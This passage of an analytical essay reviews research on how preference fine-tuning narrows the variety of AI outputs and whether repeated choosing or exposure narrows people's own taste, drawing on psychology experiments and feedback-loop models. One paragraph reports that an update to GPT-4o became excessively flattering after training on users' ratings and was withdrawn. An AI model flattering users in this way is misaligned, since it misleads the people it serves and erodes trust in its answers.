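Jiang and colleagues measured the result of all these stages together. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. The main paper covers 25 of these models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the responses' embeddings point in the same direction. Responses from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

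In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, is far too low a baseline for judging these figures. Any two relevant answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, they looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

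Some similarity remains after this correction. Ordinary pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, down from 90.2% of the older responses. They chose the topic because Jiang and colleagues had featured it, and it was one of the least varied of the 12 they tested.

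We lack a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also use that metaphor most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Current models seem to concentrate heavily on a few ideas, but we can't yet say how much more they do so than people. Neither paper isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning.

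### Asking for something else

A narrow default matters less if users can get different outputs by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that a change of prompt restores much of the missing variety. When asked five times for a joke about cars, a model told the same joke each time. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it told five different ones. After DPO, Tulu 3's poems had a diversity score of 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with this method, compared with 45.4% for the base model. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

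When people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93, and a request for a list with probabilities 3.01. Most of the gain came from asking for several jokes at once, which lets the model avoid repeating itself, so asking for probabilities may matter less. The plain list helped much less for poems and stories.

Rewording a single request has a smaller effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among the responses they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Karouzos and colleagues say that prompting and sampling can't solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off the model's written reasoning, which is quite different from asking for variety.

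Training can also damage a model's ability to follow such requests. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, showed this with questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained models to favour one side, using supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO, and tested them on new questions. Two things happened as training went on:

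- Default collapse: without instructions, the models increasingly chose the trained side. Under supervised fine-tuning, this reached nearly all questions early in the first pass through the data.
- Loss of steerability: the models became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to.

The second effect could mean that a model refuses the instruction or that it can no longer interpret it. To test this, the researchers asked the models which answer matched a described viewpoint. When steering failed, the models usually got this question wrong too. Further training on only these questions restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged, so developers may be able to have a strong default without giving up the alternatives.

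The experiment deliberately used training examples that all favoured the same side, except in some of the RLHF runs. Commercial models instead learn from many mixed signals. After the models had stopped choosing the other side from two options, they kept some ability to argue for it in their own words, but this also declined with more training. So after enough training on storms, a model may respond less well to a user who types "in fog".

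### Too little variety, or too much?

Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people, whereas the comparisons above use the base model or an ideal of variety as the standard. They take the probability that two independent answers to the same question match (a "collision") and divide the model's probability by the human one. If people split 60/40 on a survey question, two random people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model splits 98/2, two of its answers agree with probability 0.96, so the ratio is 0.96/0.52, or about 1.8. A model that splits 50/50 has a ratio just below 1 because its answers are slightly more varied than people's.

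The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models, using ratios in which a value above 1 means a model's outputs varied less than people's. On three large social surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of the solutions, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuned models therefore aren't always narrower than people, and making their outputs more diverse can make them less like people's.

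Their remedy is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human answers. With enough answers, ratios above and below 1 both moved towards 1. They also prove that the gap between the model's and people's collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that closely matches the distribution of human answers must therefore give answers about as varied as people's.

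A model can have a ratio of 1 and still get people's opinions wrong, for example by answering 40/60 where people answer 60/40. The remedy also requires human answers from the right population, which are easier to get for survey questions than for stories or pictures. Still, training on many people's answers made overly uniform models more varied, which fits well with the Olmo results, where supervised training on two models' answers made Think narrower.

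### More than one round

Nearly all these measurements compare a model before and after a single sequence of training stages, so they can't confirm what the formula predicts for repeated rounds, in which each new model supplies the outputs for the next set of choices.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) followed models through several rounds of training in *Progress or Regress?*. In their version of iterative DPO, a model generated 50 answers to each problem, a program marked them, and DPO trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The resulting model generated the answers for the next round. They tested this on three open models in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They compared it with repeated supervised fine-tuning on correct answers and with a mixture of the two methods. On a set of school mathematics problems, iterative DPO raised one model's accuracy from 62% to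 71%.

Accuracy generally stopped improving after four or five rounds, and the diversity of solutions declined over the rounds. We would expect this from the formula, because a correct answer stays correct and the rewards are therefore fixed. But these experiments involved no human choices, and there seems to be no comparable study that measures diversity over many rounds of people choosing between a model's outputs.

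Companies do train on their users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. The following month, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The episode shows that training on some users' ratings can change how a model behaves towards everyone. It isn't evidence of lost diversity, because OpenAI's account included no measure of it.

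## Does repeated choosing narrow the chooser's taste?

Developers can train a model on people's choices without changing what those people like. Someone who has picked fifty pictures of lighthouses in storms may still like pictures of lighthouses in fog as much as before. Their taste has narrowed only if choosing the pictures, or looking at them, has changed what they would pick from a fixed, varied set.

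Psychologists were studying how choice and repeated exposure affect liking long before generative models existed. Choosing something seems to make people like it slightly more. Seeing something repeatedly tends to raise liking at first and may later lower it. But most of these studies measure how much people like particular items, and a person can come to like one item more without liking fewer kinds of things.

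In the earlier example, a person values storm, sun and fog at 2, 1 and 0, and picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the value of storms rises to 3, the shares become 84%, 11% and 4%, a narrower taste. If it falls to 1 because the person is bored with storms, the shares become 42%, 42% and 16%, a broader taste. If all three values rise by 1, the shares don't change.

### Liking what you chose

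In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced what is now called the free-choice experiment. People rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers call the sum of these two changes the "spread". The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people reduce by deciding it wasn't so good.

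Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this design can produce a spread even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose a person rates a stormy lighthouse and a foggy one at 7 out of 10. Ratings are a bit random, and over many ratings the storm would average 7.5 and the fog 6.5. The person will probably choose the storm. On the second rating, the storm will rise and the fog will fall by half a point each on average, for a spread of 1. Even if only three quarters of such people choose their real favourite, the average spread is still 0.5. The experiment counts this spread as a change in taste, although the preference existed before the choice and the first rating missed it.

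In a test of the argument, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first placed 7th and 9th. The average spread was 2.20 places for the half who chose between the two rankings, as in Brehm's design, and 1.75 places for the half who chose only after the second ranking. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, so most of the apparent effect came from the design.

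The difference of 0.45 places was not statistically significant. But with 40 people in each group and a lot of variation between them, the true effect of choosing could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 1.8 places. The experiment therefore showed that the old method was faulty, but did not show that choice has no effect. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* adds that Chen and Risen's theorem is false as stated, because people with fixed preferences can also produce a negative spread, but it agrees that researchers should abandon the original design.

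### Experiments that correct the flaw

Researchers have since found several ways around the problem. One is to use a late-choosing group like Chen and Risen's as the control. Another is to make the choice carry no information about what the person likes. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe an experiment in which people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for 2 milliseconds, when the screen had shown only strings of nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to destinations that a computer had chosen for them. Other researchers used sleight of hand to give people the face they had just rejected, and people then chose that face more often the next time.

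Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected experiments and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 from an earlier analysis of uncorrected experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies covering 2,191 people and estimated an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that publication bias explained it. If two groups differ by 0.40 standard deviations, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

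So the effect is probably real but modest, and it may depend on what people are choosing. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested for it using lotteries that paid real money. Each person first made eight choices, each between a "target" lottery and an alternative. People were randomly assigned to see either plainly better alternatives, so that they would reject the targets, or plainly worse ones, so that they would accept them. Each person then chose between every target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people who had never picked a plainly worse lottery, those who had accepted the targets chose them again an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

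This is good evidence that choosing alone has little effect on preferences between lotteries, but it is less informative about pictures. People can read a lottery's odds and prizes, but they have to work out how much they like a picture, and may use their past choices as a clue. The first eight choices were also so easy that nobody had a reason to feel uncomfortable about them. In four of the eight later pairs, at least 86% of people chose the target whatever they had done before, which left little room for an increase. In the four harder pairs, the averages were about 60% and 58%.

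It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. One experiment followed people up after three years, and some later papers cite it as evidence of a lasting change. Izuma and Murayama doubt this because people made the control choices three years after the others, and their consistency may have changed in that time. The follow-up also didn't report a significant difference from the control condition at three years.

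### From one storm to all storms

A person who chooses repeatedly among AI outputs rarely sees the same picture twice. If choosing a picture of a stormy lighthouse made people like only that picture more, their taste in lighthouses would hardly change. For their taste to narrow, they would also have to like other pictures of storms more.

Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, propose that it does. In their model, each option *o* has a list of attributes, such as how dark the sky is. A person has a preferred level *p* for each attribute and pays it a certain amount of attention *w*. The option's appeal is

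$$a(o) = -\gamma\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(o_j - p_j)^2}$$

This is the negative distance between the option and the person's ideal, so closer options appeal more. The constant γ sets how strongly distance matters, and the Luce rule converts appeal into choice probabilities. After every choice, the model adjusts *p* and *w* to make that choice more likely next time. Picking a dark sky moves the ideal towards darkness, which makes every other dark picture more appealing too.

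Hornsby and Love simulated a chooser who began with no preference between two types of option, which shared one attribute and differed in the other. By chance, the early choices favoured one type. The chooser came to prefer that type, chose it more often and paid more attention to the attribute that set it apart. This happened even though the menus never narrowed, since each one offered an option of each type. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses what happens when the menus also change.

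Hornsby and Love ran two experiments to test whether people update their tastes the way the simulation assumes. In one, people designed a toy robot and then preferred a pattern they had never seen before if it was on their robot's back. In the other, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They were then more likely to agree with a political belief the chosen candidate revealed, whether left-wing or right-wing.

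In both cases, people came to like a feature because it was attached to something they had chosen. Repeated choosing could narrow taste only if preferences spread in this way. But these experiments tested how an initial choice affected related features, and didn't measure the range of things people liked after many rounds. Some of the political result may also come from loyalty to a candidate, which people are unlikely to feel toward a lighthouse.

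Hornsby and Love cite a study of 283,000 British supermarket shoppers, who were more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already repeated it. This fits the model, but a similar pattern can appear when tastes are fixed. Suppose half of shoppers rebuy a product 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average rate is 70%, but it is 76% among those who have already rebought the product once and 88% among those who have done so five times in a row. The rate rises without any change in individual tastes because the less loyal shoppers drop out of the group faster. An analysis has to separate these two explanations before it can treat a rising rate as preference drift.

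### Liking what you see

People might also come to like storms just from seeing so many of them. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to improve a person's attitude to it. Some of the evidence came from word counts. When 100 students judged 154 pairs of opposites, such as "better" and "worse", the word most of them preferred was also the more common one in 126 pairs. But people may simply write more about good things, so Zajonc also reviewed experiments in which researchers controlled how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. People gave better ratings to the ones they had seen more often.

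People can come to prefer something they've seen before even if they don't remember seeing it. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, describe an experiment in which people saw polygons five times each, for a millisecond at a time. When people later saw each polygon next to a new one, they preferred the old one 60% of the time but identified it as familiar only 48% of the time, which is about chance. So we can't rely on people to notice that exposure has changed their taste.

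Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves relating liking to the number of exposures. Overall, liking rose with repeated exposure and then fell. This pattern appeared for things people saw but not for things they heard.

Szpunar and colleagues found that repetition increased liking for music under certain conditions. In their first experiment, 50 students heard short, mechanical sequences of piano notes up to 64 times. Some students concentrated on a story in one ear while the notes played quietly in the other, and they liked a sequence more the more often it had played. Others had to count the notes, and their liking barely changed. With real music, students who listened closely liked pieces more at first and then less as the repetitions increased, while background listeners kept liking them more.

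People choosing between pictures look at them closely, so the attentive listeners are probably the better comparison. This suggests that people are more likely to tire of AI pictures of storms when choosing among a generator's outputs than when seeing the pictures in the background of websites.

### Boredom and the search for something new

The usual explanation for this rise and fall in liking is that people like something more as it becomes familiar and stops seeming strange or threatening, but they also get bored with it, and the boredom eventually has the larger effect. When people choose repeatedly among AI outputs, boredom works against narrowing because it makes them like the options they see most often less.

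It is hard to predict when boredom will set in. Szpunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which liking for reproductions of artworks peaked at about five exposures, then fell steadily. Liking never fell when the same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of men and with nonsense syllables. In other experiments, liking was still not falling after 80 exposures. A person who gets four pictures a round will have seen 40 lighthouses after ten rounds, most of them stormy. That would be more than enough to cause boredom if each storm counted as a repetition of the last. But the experiments mostly repeated identical items, and we don't know how different a new storm has to look to feel fresh.

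Testing the chooser's taste at only one time could also give the wrong answer. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that experiments on exposure usually show people the items first and ask for ratings afterwards. Liking tends to rise in these experiments, but ratings tend to fall when people have to judge the same items over and over. A person in a loop judges continuously, so they may seem tired of storms at the end of a session but be fonder of them a week later.

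A bored user also needs something different to choose. On Picbreeder, a user who had seen enough faces could branch from a picture of an insect instead. When every picture on the menu shows a storm, a bored user can only pick a storm or leave. If the user leaves, the record of choices ends with a run of storms, and developers who train a model on it won't learn that the user was bored.

Some people will also pick a foggy lighthouse because the last five were stormy. The Luce rule with fixed values cannot represent this preference for variety. If someone alternates between storm and fog because they enjoy the change, a reward model will score the two equally. Training on those scores could then favour whichever one the image generator already makes more often, and the person would lose the alternation they enjoyed.

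### Learning, settling or narrowing?

Designers of interactive evolution have long assumed that users' preferences change during a session, but they tend to see this as progress. Babbar-Sebens and Minsker designed their case-based micro interactive genetic algorithm, used to design groundwater monitoring, for preferences that change as users learn what designs are possible. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, also attribute the change mainly to learning. As the search goes on, people see more of the available trade-offs and may realise that what they first asked for was inadequate.

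A person might ask for a tall lighthouse and discover after several rounds that they care more about the sky. Shavarani and colleagues would call the sky a hidden objective, because it matters to the user but the program isn't optimizing it. Their program searches the user's rankings of candidates for such objectives. It is also designed to detect when the user's preferences have changed, and then discards earlier rankings that are out of date or conflict with newer ones.

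They review other ways of coping with such changes. One program gives less weight to a user's older judgments and makes its population more diverse. Another keeps an archive of earlier solutions and brings back those that suit the user's new preferences. A generator that has learned to make only storms can't do this because it has no alternatives left to bring back.

Other interactive programs are designed on the assumption that a user's judgment fluctuates at first and then settles. One such method starts with a large population sorted into rough groups, and the user judges only the candidate at the centre of each group. Once the user's judgments are stable, the method makes the groups finer and the population smaller. This saves effort, but stable judgments don't necessarily mean that the user has explored enough, since the remaining candidates may simply be alike. The fatigue described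 earlier can also make a user inconsistent again late in the session.

A settled taste can look like a narrowed one even in a good test. Recall the exponent γ that Sanborn and Griffiths used for how consistently a person chooses. If practice raises it from 1 to 2, a person who values storm, sun and fog at 2, 1 and 0 will pick the storm 87% of the time instead of 67%. That is close to the 84% that results when the value of storms rises by 1, but the two changes affect the other options differently:

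| What changed | Storm | Sun | Fog | Odds of sun over fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Storms became more appealing | 84% | 11% | 4% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Choices became more consistent | 87% | 12% | 2% | 7.4 to 1 |

A person who likes storms best and prefers sun to fog may start choosing storms more often because they have grown fonder of storms or because they have become better at telling what they like. Only the second change would also make them choose sun over fog more reliably. Counting only how often people pick their favourite can't distinguish the two.

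Learning can also broaden a taste. If a user had never seen a good picture of a foggy lighthouse, their first rating of fog may have been a guess, and they may learn to like it during the session, but only if the program shows them some. Learning about one's taste could therefore broaden it in a program with varied menus and narrow it in one whose menus have already converged.

We can't tell from any of this which effect is most common. Shavarani and colleagues simulated the preference changes in their experiments by giving an artificial user one formula for its preferences and later switching to another. The experiments show how well a program handles a change that the researchers planned, but not whether real users broaden their taste, narrow it or merely become surer of it.

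### What listening records can show

In 2020, Ashton Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users' listening was less varied when it came from recommendations than when they found the music themselves. Users whose listening became more varied over time also came to rely less on recommendations. But people who want variety may search for music themselves, so these correlations don't show that recommendations narrowed anyone's listening.

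David Holtz and colleagues reported a randomised experiment on Spotify in the same year. One group received podcast recommendations based on their own music listening, while the other received recommendations of podcasts popular among people of a similar age and background. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%. They reduced the variety of what each person listened to by about 12% but increased the variety across all users together by about 6%.

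These two results are compatible because each person's range can narrow while the differences between people grow, as with the neighbours who came to like only storms or only sunshine. A company that looked only at its total audience would not notice the narrowing.

The experiment measured what people played, which depends partly on what the app offered them, so it doesn't directly show whether their taste changed. The recommendations also affected listening in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, which hints at a broader influence. People may have developed a taste for the recommended kind of podcast, or they may just have gone back for the next episode of a show they had discovered. To separate the two, researchers could give both groups the same varied recommendations again and see whether the difference in listening disappears. If it does, the recommendations had changed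 little beyond what people were offered. If it persists for months, including among new shows, a change in taste becomes more likely.

### Exposure to AI-generated work

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fixed-set test for generative models. The researchers first showed that image generators make unusually attractive people even when nobody asks for beauty. In a sample that 550 people rated from 1 to 7, photographs of real people averaged 3.10. Faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. The researchers name training on users' preferences as one reason to expect this, but they can't separate its effect from that of other differences between generators.

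They then asked 570 people to evaluate job applicants. Everyone began by rating the same four candidates. Participants were then randomly assigned to see more applicants with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces that people had rated as highly attractive. Finally, everyone judged an identical set of candidates with photographs of real people. Those who had seen the AI faces rated these candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and advanced fewer of them to an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

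Because assignment was random and the final set was identical, the AI faces must have caused the difference. The experiment is good evidence that generated images can change how people judge other things. But it is evidence of a contrast effect, in which ordinary faces seem worse after very attractive ones. If all the real candidates lost the same amount of appeal, people would still choose between them as before, just as raising or lowering all three lighthouse values equally leaves the shares unchanged. The participants also weren't steering the generator, so the experiment can't show what repeated choosing would have added.

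Over longer periods, people report that their preferences are quite stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to people who had described in 2023 how they wanted an AI model to behave. About 22 months later, 488 of 530 (92%) agreed that their old answer still represented their preferences. A dramatic change in what people consciously want from AI therefore seems unlikely. However, the researchers showed people their earlier answers before asking, which probably encouraged agreement. The answers were also broad principles, so a person could go on wanting an assistant to be "honest and concise" while coming to prefer a certain style of joke, and the polygon experiment suggests they might not notice.

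Most experiments on AI art have not studied repetition. *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting*, for example, recorded each person's response to each painting only once. Its discussion of limitations recommends repeated-exposure studies to find out how responses change as viewers gain experience.

Two better-known studies measured writers' output and opinions rather than their taste. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that writers who could use AI-generated ideas wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but that were more similar to each other. The writers may have borrowed similar ideas and still enjoy reading as many kinds of story as before. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. In a later survey, the writers' opinions leaned towards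 that side. This is a change in the people themselves, but it concerns one opinion, and arguments can change an opinion more easily than a taste such as a liking for fog.

### A test that would isolate taste

Researchers could extend the before-and-after test described earlier to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of seeing. Everyone would first choose between pairs of lighthouses from a varied set, and researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four groups.

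| | Menus become more alike | Menus stay varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Person chooses** | Steers a generator for many rounds | Picks from menus that don't respond to the picks |
| **Person only looks** | Sees the menus of someone who steered | Sees the same kind of varied menus |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of choosing, and comparing the columns gives the effect of seeing many similar pictures. People who only look at the narrowing menus should start with the same favourite as the person whose menus they see. Otherwise, someone who prefers fog might spend the session looking at pictures of storms, and the comparison would mix the effect of choosing with the effect of seeing unwanted pictures.

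Afterwards, everyone would choose from the original set again. Comparing the groups across the whole set avoids the flaw in Brehm's design, because it doesn't sort pictures by whether a person chose them during the session. The set should include pairs without the person's favourite, such as sun against fog, to show whether choices have merely become more consistent. It should also include kinds of picture that the generator had stopped making. People should say which pictures they would be happy to have, as well as which they like best, because someone who now picks storms nearly every time might still be glad to get fog.

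The researchers would repeat the test after a week and again after a few months. Boredom with storms should fade once people stop seeing them. If a narrower taste also disappears within a week, the loop has had only a passing effect on the person, and varied menus could undo it. If the change lasts, the researchers would need to test whether people's taste recovers once they see other kinds of picture again.

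Such an experiment would need about 230 people who choose and 230 who only look to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, Izuma and Murayama's estimate, at the usual 5% threshold. If the effect were 0.40, about 100 of each would be enough. Testing whether choosing matters more when the menus are narrowing would take considerably more people, because it requires comparing the effect of choosing between two conditions.

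## What happens when model and taste adapt to each other?

If people do come to like the kinds of picture they see most often, a generator that makes slightly more storms than suns would make them fonder of storms, and their choices would then train it to make even more storms. This would not require people to have a strong preference at the start, or the generator to have a strong bias.

### Two styles and a changing taste

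Recall the formula for retraining a generator on a person's picks, where *p* is the share of storms and *q* is the chance of picking the storm from a mixed pair:

$$p' = p\,[\,p + 2q(1-p)\,]$$

Now let *q* change too, by moving halfway towards the generator's new share after each round:

$$q' = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + p')$$

Suppose a person starts out indifferent between storms and suns (*q* = 0.5), and a generator makes 60% storms. The person's first picks leave the generator at 60%. But after a round of seeing more storms than suns, the person picks the storm 55% of the time, and from then on both percentages rise.

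| Rounds | Storms in the output | Storms picked from mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 62% | 59% |
| 4 | 72% | 67% |
| 6 | 87% | 80% |

If the generator starts with 40% storms, suns take over in the same way. With a fixed, indifferent taste, the generator would have stayed at 60/40 or 40/60. Even a generator that starts at 51/49 reaches 87% in 13 rounds.

The loop can reverse a person's preference. Suppose the person starts by picking the sun in 60% of mixed pairs, while 60% of the generator's output is storms. If the person's taste is fixed, suns make up 84% of the output after ten rounds. If the taste adapts, storms make up 84% of the output and the person picks them 78% of the time. Someone who looked only at the tenth round would think the generator had learned what the person liked.

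That outcome depends on how fast taste changes, and moving halfway each round is very fast. If *q* moves only 1% of the way each round, suns come to dominate the output, because the generator adapts to the person long before the person adapts to it. The indifferent person's loop also slows down. After 20 rounds, storms make up 69% of the output and the person picks them 52% of the time.

Reference data split equally between storms and suns can prevent the takeover, but in this example only if it makes up at least a third of the training data, whatever the speed of drift. Both the generator and the person then return to 50/50 from any starting point. If reference data makes up only 10%, they settle at 94% storms or 94% suns, depending on where they started. With a fixed 60/40 taste, the same 10% led to 79% storms from every start, so the starting point matters here because the person's taste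 changes.

### Many possible winners

Wei, Xie, Zhu and Zhang analyse this kind of loop for any number of types of output in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, a paper from October 2026. They describe each output *x* by a list of features φ(*x*), scaled to length 1, and a person's taste by a list of weights *w*. An output's value is the sum of its features multiplied by the matching weights. People choose by the Luce rule, with values multiplied by a sharpness τ, so a higher τ means more consistent choices. The generator and the taste then change as follows:

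$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

In the first equation, η is the share of training data that comes from people's picks, and the rest is reference data. *H* is the factor by which people's choices raise or lower an output's share. In the second equation, taste moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the generator's new output. A person's picks don't directly affect their taste, so the model includes the effect of seeing pictures but not of choosing them.

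Without reference data, the generator's mix stops changing only when the person values everything it still makes equally. Any single type of output can therefore be an end state, in which the generator makes only that type and the person's taste matches it, so there are at least as many end states as types. Wei and colleagues prove that a type with a large enough early advantage will take over completely. In this state, called lock-in, the early advantage has become self-sustaining and the alternatives no longer recover.

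The proof requires the winning type to start with a very large advantage. If the types have no features in common, τ is 5 and menus are very large, that type must already make up more than 87.5% of the output, and the person's taste must be close to it. With menus of two, it must make up more than 99.99%. So the theorem shows that a nearly complete takeover will finish, but not how one begins. In the example with only two styles, a takeover can begin at 51%.

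The theorem about reference data is also much weaker in practice than it sounds. It guarantees a single end state, reached from any starting point, if

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The term with *L*<sub>w</sub> is the extra requirement that changing taste adds. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, the condition requires η to be below about 10⁻¹⁰, or one pick per ten billion training examples. Even if people chose almost at random, picks would have to make up less than a sixth of the data to meet it. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the paper describes the constants as worst-case. In the example with two styles, picks can make up two thirds of the data.

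### What the image experiments tested

Wei and colleagues simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, using a formula in place of a person and an image classifier's ten class probabilities as the features. In each round, the generator made 10,000 pictures, the chooser picked 5,000, and the generator trained on 5,000 pictures drawn from the picks and any reference data. When the chooser started with a taste only for airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it started with a taste only for cats, cats came to dominate the output instead.

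With 90% reference data, spread evenly over the classes, the output stayed close to even from both starting points. With 50%, airplanes levelled off at about half the output. The theorem doesn't cover these settings, because even η = 0.1 is about a billion times too large. These results are therefore separate evidence that reference data works.

The results without reference data are weak evidence that taste and model reinforce each other, because selection alone can explain them. The chooser wanted only airplanes from the start, and the drift rate β was only 0.01, so at least 82% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds, whatever the generator had made. At τ = 5, an airplane gets about 148 times the weight of any other picture. With very large menus, a generator that learned perfectly from the picks would go from 10% airplanes to 94% in one round. The actual generator took longer,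 presumably because each round of training was brief and imperfect.

Airplanes took over more slowly at a drift rate of β = 0.3 than at 0.01. The generator was still making all ten classes in the early rounds, so the simulated taste spread towards the other nine and the choices became less one-sided. The taste swung back towards airplanes only after they had become common. Drift pulls taste towards the output, so it broadens a narrow taste as long as the output is more varied than the taste.

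The reported runs don't test whether the model and the chooser's taste can narrow together from a nearly neutral start. That test would require an indifferent chooser and a slightly uneven generator, and no run had both.

The basic pattern seems reliable. Three runs of another image generator all reached 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produced over 90% sports stories after ten rounds with a chooser who wanted sports. But real training can be far from the theory, since GPT-2's output was uneven even when it trained only on an even mix of four kinds of news.

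### Keeping variety at a lower cost

Reference data for rare subjects may cost more to collect, so Wei and colleagues looked for the cheapest reference data that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of the output each. They set the cost of an airplane or car picture at 1, and the cost of a picture from the four protected classes at 25 to 30.

Their method assumes the worst case, in which people never pick any of the four classes. If reference data is 33% of the training data and frogs are 24.3% of the reference data, frogs still make up 8% of the training data. The same is true of the other three classes, and the small remainder of the reference data goes to cars. The table compares this design with an even mix of all ten classes after 20 rounds.

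| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Even mix | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed data cost a third less than the even mix that met the target. The real saving may be smaller, because the researchers tried only two amounts of the even mix. Using 60% of the even mix would have cost 49,200 and might also have met the target. The designed data also contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing protects those classes if choosers ignore them.

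The method did worse on text. The aim was to keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output. The designed data reached 14.0%, compared with 12.0% for an even mix that cost a quarter less.

In this theory, a person's taste in the end state equals the average features of the output. A developer who chooses the reference data therefore helps decide both what people see and what they come to like. The paper acknowledges that someone could use the same method to filter content out.

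### Tastes that recover

All of this assumes that taste moves towards whatever the generator makes. The paper's appendix discusses variations, such as having people respond less strongly to outputs far from their taste, or respond to one random picture at a time. The researchers didn't run any of these variations, and in all of them taste still moves towards the output on average. Studies of recommendation systems have considered a wider range of possibilities, mostly in theory and simulation.

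Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, use the same drift rule to represent the mere exposure effect. But they think a model is unlikely to match real behaviour if it predicts that people will end up consuming almost only one type of content, which is what happens in the end states without reference data. One alternative they propose is hedonic adaptation, in which taste drifts back towards a personal baseline regardless of what the person sees.

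Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, use a similar anchor in a model of news readers. An opinion *o* lies between −1 and 1, and each article takes a position *a* of either −1 or 1. After each article, the opinion becomes

$$o_{t+1} = \alpha\,o_0 + \beta\,o_t + \gamma\,a_t$$

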